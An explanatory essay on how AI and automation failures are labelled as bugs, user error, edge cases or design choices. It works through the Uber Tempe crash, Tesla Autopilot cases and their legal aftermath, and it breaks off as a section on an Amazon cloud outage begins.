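# How AI failures are explained: bug, user error, edge case or design choice

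## What the labels mean and why they matter

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm, the company that built it may blame a bug, a user's mistake, or a situation so rare that nobody could have planned for it. Critics often reply that the system did roughly what it was built to do and that the design is at fault. Each explanation also implies who should answer for the harm and what has to change to prevent it from happening again.

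A 2018 dispute over facial recognition is typical. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, tested Amazon's service, Rekognition, which falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress with arrest mugshots. Such services score how similar two faces are and report a match if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but fewer misses. Amazon answered that the ACLU had misused the tool and had not applied the recommended thresholds. Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, objects that this answer leaves little room to ask which default thresholds are acceptable and who has the power to set them. Both sides accepted that the tool had produced the matches, but they disagreed about whether to attribute the threshold setting to the user or to the product. Amazon later also blamed "user error" for an outage of its cloud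 service.

### The labels and their remedies

An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. A defect, or bug, is a way the built system differs from what its makers intended or specified. A design choice is a decision, made before the incident, about what the system should do, how to train it or where to use it. Many design choices are tradeoffs, such as setting a matching threshold, in which the designer accepts more of one risk or drawback to get less of another.

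Operator error, or user error, attributes a failure to what the person running or supervising the system did. (Medical-device standards prefer "use error", which does not imply that the user was at fault.) Misuse is using a product in a way its maker forbids or says it did not intend. An edge case is a rare situation that the designers did not foresee or chose not to cover. The difference matters because choosing not to cover a situation is a design choice.

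| Label | What a speaker claims by using it | Who has to answer | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (bug) | The system departed from what its makers intended | The maker, for faulty building or testing | Repair the fault and test more |
| Design choice | The system did what someone had decided, and the decision was a bad one | The people who made or approved the decision | Change the design, or withdraw the product |
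| Operator error | The person in charge of the system acted wrongly | That person, sometimes the employer | Training, discipline, clearer instructions |
| Misuse | Someone used the product against its terms or purpose | The user | Enforce the rules, block the use |
| Edge case | The situation was too rare to plan for | Often nobody | Add the case to the tests or the training data |

The remedies in the right-hand column compete for the same money and attention, so a wrong label can leave the real cause unfixed. Santoro (2026), a professor of management, makes this argument in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* He discusses a US missile strike in February 2026 that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as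 a military facility, which was at least ten years out of date. Some commentators blamed the use of AI in targeting, but new limits on AI would not have corrected the database. Santoro argues that a human analyst reading the same database would have reached the same conclusion, so the people who maintained and verified the data should answer for the strike.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the data when the model is at fault. Better data will not fix a model that draws a wild inference from an accurate observation, such as one that classes every vehicle of a certain type as a military target after combatants have used a single civilian one. Santoro's distinction between bad data and bad systems is useful but less clear-cut than he suggests. He points out himself that an algorithm can spread one false entry across many decisions, faster than a person could. Connecting a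 system to a database without checking the age of its entries is also a design choice.

### The specification test, and how training blurs it

Most arguments over these labels are about whether the system followed its specification, the written or at least intended account of what it should do. A system that departed from its specification has a defect. If the system followed it and harm still occurred, attention shifts to the people who wrote the specification or to the person who was using the system.

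*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the test to two older machines. One was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses. When a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, as if it had delivered nothing, and the technician gave the dose again. The technician could only learn what had happened from patients who reported pain. The fault turned out to lie in the software, so the machine had failed to perform as designed, although someone could have called it operator error because the technician typed the wrong commands.

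Elish's second case is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. She argues that the system performed as designed, and that the failure lay in how people had designed and maintained it. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout the accident. Her verdict is a little too simple, because she also reports that a relief valve jammed open when it should have closed, which is a defect by any definition. One accident can involve a defect, a bad design choice and an operator's mistake, and the specification test sorts these parts without ranking them.

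Another weakness of the test is that a specification can differ from what its makers intended. In 2021 British air accident investigators found that the airline TUI had been miscalculating the weight of its flights. Its software classed every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child, with a weight of about 77 pounds instead of about 152. The software followed its rule, but the rule did not do what the airline needed. The investigators attributed the error to cultural differences in how people understand the word "Miss". Judged only against the specification, this was not a bug, though most engineers would call it one.

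Trained models make these labels harder to apply. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but the makers of a trained model choose examples, a training procedure and a measure of success, and the model's behaviour comes out of the training. Most of that behaviour is never written down, so there is often nothing to compare it with. One of Ananny's examples is Twitter's picture-cropping tool, which relied on records of where people look in an image. In 2021 an internal audit found that the tool treated white people as more salient than Black people. The skew followed from the company's decision to learn from human gazes and didn't require a written rule favouring white faces. A result can be unintended and still come from a deliberate choice, so a company's statement that it never meant the result doesn't rule out a design choice.

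Often the nearest thing a trained model has to a specification is an error rate. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94 per cent accurate both in testing and in use, but misses a patient's tumour. The developers can reply that the model is performing as expected, since 6 per cent of its answers were expected to be wrong. If the patient's family won't accept an average as an excuse for one missed tumour, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if the family rejects that too, the developers can go back to the average. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a see-saw. The developers can switch between the two excuses because each assumes a different specification.

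Some error is unavoidable. Santoro calls a degree of unpredictability an inherent property of statistical inference, which has to be accepted to get abilities that rule-based software lacks. Cooper and colleagues agree that some error is unavoidable, and note that practitioners usually distrust a model with 100 per cent accuracy because it has probably memorised its training examples. But this does not make any particular error rate unavoidable, because somebody judged 94 per cent good enough for patients and decided whether a doctor would look at the same image.

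How a failure is labelled also depends on what the specification covers. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Research had shown that pilots handle such sudden handovers badly, but no certificate covered the handover itself. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under its certification standards, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilot.

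### Product law and the reasonable alternative

American product liability law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and it can treat a product as defective even when the product followed its specification. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the main categories of defect in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable even after taking all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and without it the product was not reasonably safe. A failure to warn means the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

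Suppose a company sells a robotic lawnmower that uses a camera to recognise children and stop. If one mower leaves the factory with a loose camera, that mower has a manufacturing defect. If the camera works badly at dusk and the manual does not mention it, the company has failed to warn. If every mower relies on the camera alone, and a cheap touch sensor would have detected a child the camera missed, the buyer's lawyer will allege a design defect.

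Many courts judge the design by weighing its risk against its utility. As an invented example, suppose the company sells 100,000 mowers, which will cause 20 serious injuries over their working life, and each injury costs $200,000. A touch sensor would prevent 15 of these injuries, saving $3 million. The sensor costs $15 per mower, or $1.5 million in all. It also makes the mower stop needlessly in long grass, and if that nuisance is valued at $10 per owner, it adds another $1 million. The alternative therefore costs $2.5 million and saves $3 million, so the camera-only mower looks defective in design. If the sensor cost $60, the total would be $7 million and the claim would probably fail. Courts seldom do the calculation this literally. They also consider what buyers expect and whether the alternative was feasible at the time of sale, and some states give more weight to consumer expectations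 than to the balance of risk and cost.

The mower also shows how the law treats "user error". An owner who mows at dusk against the manual's advice acts unwisely, but the company could foresee that people would do it. Under the *Restatement*, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Careless use may reduce what the owner can recover, or in some cases defeat the claim, but it does not by itself make the design reasonable.

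The categories fit AI imperfectly. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" at all. An engineer would call a coding mistake present in every copy a bug, yet it resembles a design defect more than a manufacturing defect such as a loose camera on a single mower. For a trained model, the alternative design may be different training data, a higher threshold, longer testing or a human check, and a plaintiff will usually need internal company documents to prove that it was available. Still, the question about alternatives suits machine learning better than the specification test does, because it does not require anyone to have written the behaviour down.

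### How responsibility gets lost, and where it lands

Responsibility for a failure involves more than compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cautions against equating responsibility with legal liability, and cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum among those who stress answerability, meaning that somebody steps forward and accounts for what happened. In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to answerability in a society that relies on computers.

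Nissenbaum called the first barrier to accountability "many hands". So many people contribute to a large system that no single decision looks like the cause. Another barrier is the bug itself. Programmers speak of bugs as an inevitable natural hazard of any substantial system, and people do not hold anyone to account for natural hazards. The computer can also serve as a scapegoat, because once people have one explanation for an injury they tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal role but had no intentions. The last barrier is ownership without liability, the software industry's habit of claiming strong property rights in its products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the licence.

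In their 2022 revision, Nissenbaum, Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning has raised every barrier. Many hands now include the makers of pre-trained models and public toolkits, which other companies build into their own products, often for purposes the original makers never specified. People can plausibly call a wider range of errors inevitable, because statistical error is part of the method. Chance has also become a scapegoat. Changing only the order in which a tumour-detection model sees its training examples can alter its performance surprisingly, and developers tend to attribute such differences to randomness, although they chose a method that depends on it. Cooper and colleagues also count the user as a scapegoat when a company alleges misuse to draw attention away from an unclear interface or a misleading account of what the product can do.

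The response to unfair discrimination by models is one encouraging counterexample. Researchers could have dismissed it as a bug or as an intrinsic property of learning from data, but the field mostly traced it to biased or unbalanced training data and began building methods to cope with it. As tools and expectations improve, people can come to see fewer failures as inevitable, and an error that was once an excusable bug can become negligence.

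Nissenbaum's barriers explain why nobody takes responsibility, while Elish studies the person who gets blamed anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designers'. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it too said that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures".

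Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the core. She argues that an explanation should also cover what others did. Managers had known of trouble with the clogging filters and kept the reactor running, and workers had cut corners when testing the valves to save the managers money and time. Timing seems to matter too. Elish expects crumple zones to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when the public can see an operator but not yet an investigation. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only a few cases.

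A label can also make a problem seem smaller without blaming anyone. In *More Than a Glitch* (2023), the data journalist Meredith Broussard objects that companies use the word "glitch" for failures that are built in. American Scientist quotes her definition of a glitch as "a temporary blip", whereas a bug, according to net.wars' review of the book, is more serious, makes software fail and deserves attention. The National Football League used race in the formula that set payouts to players with brain injuries, and Black players received thousands of dollars less. The formula was working as written. The league removed race from it only after a federal judge intervened, and Broussard worries that such single repairs don't change the habit of building race into formulas. Nissenbaum thought even "bug" was too forgiving, but she and Broussard both warn that such words make a lasting arrangement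 look like an accident.

Ananny asks what it would take for people to treat such a failure as everyone's business. His main example comes from his own university, the University of Southern California, which used software to watch students through their webcams during online exams. A task force he sat on confirmed that the software's face detection had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students. The vendor promised an update that the university could not independently verify. The vendor also suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads still, which left them to compensate for the software's flaw.

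The task force could have defined the error narrowly, as a fault in the face detection, or more broadly, to include the expectation that every student has a quiet room and even a business model of large classes with standardised exams. The university chose the narrow reading. It judged the software unreliable and dropped that one product, but kept its plagiarism detectors and its large classes. The gap in error rates existed whatever anyone called it (though the task force found no evidence that it had harmed a student), so Ananny's conclusion that algorithmic errors are made and not found goes too far if taken literally. But people do decide how much of the surroundings to count as part of the error. In Ananny's account, an error becomes a public problem when people cannot opt out of it, its consequences are shared and fixing it takes collective action. *Oops?* (Ananny and Hudson, 2025)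 adds that whether a system "works" or "fails" depends partly on who has the power to diagnose it, repair it and assign responsibility.

### Four questions to ask of an incident

These arguments suggest four questions that a reader can ask about any incident, whatever label the system's maker has given it.

1. Did the system do what it was specified or trained to do? A "no" points towards a defect. A "yes" clears the machinery and leaves the people who set its task.

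2. Had someone chosen the behaviour or accepted the risk beforehand? This needs evidence from before the incident, such as a test result, an internal warning or a default setting, because afterwards almost everyone will say that they did not want the harm.

3. Was another design available, and at what cost? Without this question "design choice" becomes an accusation that fits every product ever made, since every product could have been different. The cost includes whatever the safer version would have done worse.

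4. What did the fix change? A company that blames the user and then alters the default has told the public something about the cause. The inference is not watertight, as a prudent company may repair more than was broken, and American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of a defect, so as not to discourage them. But a repair has to act on something in particular, and that makes it harder to keep vague than a statement to the press.

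## Drivers blamed for crashes of automated cars: Uber and Tesla

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was steering and braking for itself, while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, so the case looks like Elish's moral crumple zone. Whether it is one depends on how much control she had in the last few seconds before the crash, which the car recorded in detail.

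### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes, and under its own regulations it does not assign fault. Its investigators had the car's sensor data and camera footage, as well as Vasquez's phone records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg.

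| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
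| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency registered, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends, alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

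Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for its class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left.

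Uber also hadn't planned for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software didn't assign them the goal of crossing, although it could still predict a crossing from their measured movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB isn't quite consistent about why. In one passage it attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk, while in another it describes software that could identify pedestrians but didn't expect them to cross there.

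With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined mainly as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. In an emergency, the software held back all braking for one second. This pause, known as action suppression, gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber explained that without the pause, false alarms would have caused needless extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software braked hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

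The collision was unavoidable only under the braking limits that Uber had set. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. Braking at 0.71 g, it needed about 87 feet to stop. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit Herzberg, but any impact would have been much slower. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped less, because Uber also capped how quickly braking could build up. Under that cap, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

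The Volvo XC90 also came with a factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking that might have stopped it, but Uber's design switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and modelled the sensors as perfect, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB's conclusion seems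 about right: it said only that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### Probable cause and contributing causes

Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from about six seconds until one second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but it recorded no input from her for the previous 19 minutes.

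The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. The street was considerably brighter than it looks in the car's video, where she appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. When police drove the same car slowly along the road at night, an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk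 while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

This ranking is open to question. The probable cause is the failure closest to the collision, but Uber's failures help explain why that failure was likely. The NTSB wrote that humans "are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation, and that they do worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that relies mainly on human vigilance despite this research has chosen a weak protection.

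However, Vasquez was streaming a television show before the car reached the public road, which is different from slowly losing concentration. The NTSB called one of her long glances deliberate distraction, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which makes the distinction somewhat less clear. Complacency may explain why she felt safe using her phone at the wheel, but she knew that Uber banned it.

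Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators using phones against its policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Until autumn 2017, each car had also carried a second employee, who logged events and could notice if the driver stopped watching the road. Uber removed the second employee after introducing the tablet, and doing so let it run more test cars.

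Uber also could not plausibly call a pedestrian away from a crosswalk an edge case. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. Uber trained operators to look out for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software had no explicit provision for them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", though he also held Vasquez and Herzberg partly responsible.

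### The prosecution of Vasquez

Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, which is a narrower question than what caused the crash. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her short letter, which she sent eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She returned the case and recommended that an expert analyse the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The remaining criminal inquiry was therefore about Vasquez.

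*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, says that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car "it was not a question of if but when".

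The defence also disputed what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she was attending to the tablet. She was not watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers' account is true, Uber's own messages distracted her, and the company's share of responsibility would be larger.

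The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could both be right, because an operator and her employer can both be negligent. The unequal outcome may partly reflect what is easy to prove. Jurors can understand a driver looking at a phone, but an inadequate safety culture is not itself a crime, so a prosecutor would have had to tie it to criminal conduct by the company. Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies, since an attentive driver could probably have stopped the car. But she had no control over the braking delay, the disabled factory system or the empty passenger seat, and nobody faced charges for those.

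### Macrae's 24 patterns

The NTSB listed more causes than the prosecutors did, and Macrae (2022) listed still more. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, he reanalysed the crash using 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He identified five sources of risk (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural), which he divided into 24 patterns. For example, "vigilance dependencies" are functions that work only if a person watches constantly, and "learning lag" occurs when a company runs tests faster than it can study the results.

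According to press reports, Uber set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed emergency braking capabilities from the software. In the month before the crash that killed Herzberg, a test car was reportedly damaged almost every other day. A few days before the crash, a manager who thought the fleet was too large for the available staff to review its near misses recommended, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

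If these reports are accurate, Uber partly traded safety for passenger comfort when it restricted braking, whereas the NTSB recorded only the company's concern about false alarms. The two motives are hard to separate, because a needless emergency stop is both uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous to the cars behind. Uber reportedly cited that danger to justify the change as a safety measure.

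Macrae's list of 24 patterns makes the case against Uber look more certain than it is. The list is based on a single crash, with no comparison group of companies that tested similar cars without killing anyone, so it can't show which patterns are dangerous and which are common in any young engineering project. The patterns also overlap. The one-second delay appears under both "disruption amplifiers" and "sensitivity smoothing". Macrae calls the framework provisional and does not rank the patterns. The list is more convincing as an argument against blaming only the driver, because several patterns describe arrangements that could work only if Vasquez never looked away.

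### Tesla and the attentive driver

Vasquez was an employee with at least three weeks of training, whereas Tesla drivers are customers. Tesla's Autopilot is also more limited than Uber's test system. It keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla has maintained that drivers remain responsible for the car because it tells them to supervise the system, both in the manual and on the screen.

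The first known death in a Tesla on Autopilot came on 7 May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Model S drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Tesla announced the death in a blog post about seven weeks later. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It called the circumstances of the impact extremely rare, said customers had driven more than 130 million miles on Autopilot without a known death, and reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

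The post therefore combined two of the usual labels, edge case and operator error. It also suggested that the person and the software had made the same mistake, although Tesla had designed the software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further in October 2016, arguing that journalists who put people off autonomous vehicles with negative articles were "killing people". His argument depends on the cars being safer overall, and even then it does not show that a particular design was as safe as it could reasonably have been.

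Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, used Brown's crash to examine how society governs machine learning in transport. He argues that "self-driving" and "autonomous" are the wrong names for such cars, which are shaped by assumptions about social needs, solvable problems and economic opportunities. He wants better "social learning", in which public institutions learn from the technology's failures, to accompany the machine learning inside companies. The names also affect blame, because a customer who hears that a car drives itself will probably watch the road less, and the maker can then fault the customer for not watching. Social learning was slow after Brown's crash. Macrae notes that in 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in a nearly identical crash.

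Two federal agencies examined Brown's death and reached different conclusions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, closed its investigation after about six months without identifying a defect. It also credited Tesla's automatic steering with a large fall in crashes. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, a sarcastic account by the vehicle-defect consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, reports a later challenge to that finding.

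In its 2017 report on Williston, the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

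These findings conflict less than they seem to. NHTSA was looking for a defect, and a system that needs an attentive driver may have no defect when the driver is attentive. The NTSB examined why the driver was inattentive and asked carmakers to develop better ways to detect inattention. It again found inattention and overreliance after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that crash investigations had raised the foreseeability of misuse as an issue with such systems. It also lists as common problems drivers' mistaken ideas about what the systems can do and their confusion about which mode a car is in.

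Tesla's view does have a reasonable basis. Soon after its Tempe report, the NTSB told the US Senate that human error was behind the large majority of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018. Driver assistance can prevent some of those deaths, but it can't work unless the driver has some duties. The disagreement is over whether a manufacturer can fulfil its own duty by telling drivers what they must do.

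NHTSA eventually moved towards the NTSB's position. It opened a new investigation in 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. NHTSA was thus treating driver misuse as partly the result of a defect in Autopilot.

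### The Benavides verdict

A jury in Miami considered the same issue in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. McGee settled with the two families, who then sued Tesla.

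Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, and there was considerable evidence for this. He was speeding and looking for his phone, and he had accepted responsibility from the first day. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed and meant the car would not brake for him. Tesla maintained that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and a driver who presses the accelerator without looking at the road would probably crash any vehicle.

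The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was careless, but they argued that Tesla had encouraged him to trust the car too much. McGee himself testified that he had trusted it too much. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the jury that even the name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead people, as Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reported. The plaintiffs also objected that Tesla let drivers switch on automatic steering on roads it was not designed for. The manual restricted the feature to controlled-access highways, but the software did not. The judge had dismissed a claim that McGee's car had a manufacturing defect before the trial, so the jury considered the design and warnings shared by every such car.

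The jurors assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. They put the compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. They also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, which brought its total to about $243 million. According to Electrek (2026), a trade publication critical of Tesla over the case, the company had turned down a $60 million settlement.

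At the end of August 2025, Tesla's lawyers asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). They complained, among other things, that jurors had heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

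Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't quite follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly even if it caused less of the harm than the driver did. But the foundation also argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible, and the split of fault does make $200 million harder to defend as a proportionate penalty.

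The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, order a new trial or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit applied to the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects more broadly to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). This part of the appeal probably matters most for other carmakers, because it concerns which alternative designs a court may hold against them.

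### The four questions for Uber and Tesla

"Bug" is a poor description of either the Uber crash or the Key Largo crash. Uber's system largely did what it was specified to do. It reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the braking delay, the loss of tracking history and the switched-off factory brakes were all features of its design. Its failure to recognise a pedestrian was an error, but Uber was testing the software because it expected errors. In Key Largo, the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control, as Tesla intended.

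**Had someone chosen the behaviour or accepted the risk beforehand?** There is strong evidence that Uber had accepted the risk, since it had removed the second employee and already knew that some operators used their phones. Tesla had received a specific warning. In September 2017, 19 months before McGee used Autopilot on an unsuitable road, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla kept a design that relied on drivers to observe those limits.

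**Was another design available, and what were its drawbacks?** Uber had used a two-person crew until about five months before the crash, so that alternative was clearly feasible. Keeping it would have meant higher wage costs and fewer cars on the road. The answer is less clear for Tesla. In 2017, General Motors began selling a rival system, Super Cruise, which used a camera to check where the driver was looking and worked only on mapped highways. This made it less convenient and limited it to fewer roads. It is also uncertain whether these features would have saved Benavides Leon. A camera may allow several seconds of inattention before it triggers a warning, and a driver without automatic steering can still drop a phone. But McGee might have been less willing to look away from the road if he had been steering.

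After the crash, Uber changed almost everything it controlled. By December 2018 it had altered its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had agreed with Volvo on which system took priority. The incompatibility had seemed to justify switching off Volvo's braking, but it took only about nine months to resolve. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and made the software account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

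In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, which weakens its original argument for delaying braking. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

Tesla's recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from highways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued after it. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

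## An Amazon cloud outage blamed on user error, not AI

Amazon's position in December 2025 was more awkward than Tesla's when it blamed its drivers. Tesla's drivers were customers, but the "user" Amazon held responsible was one of its own engineers, who was using an Amazon coding tool on an Amazon service.

### The interruption of Cost Explorer

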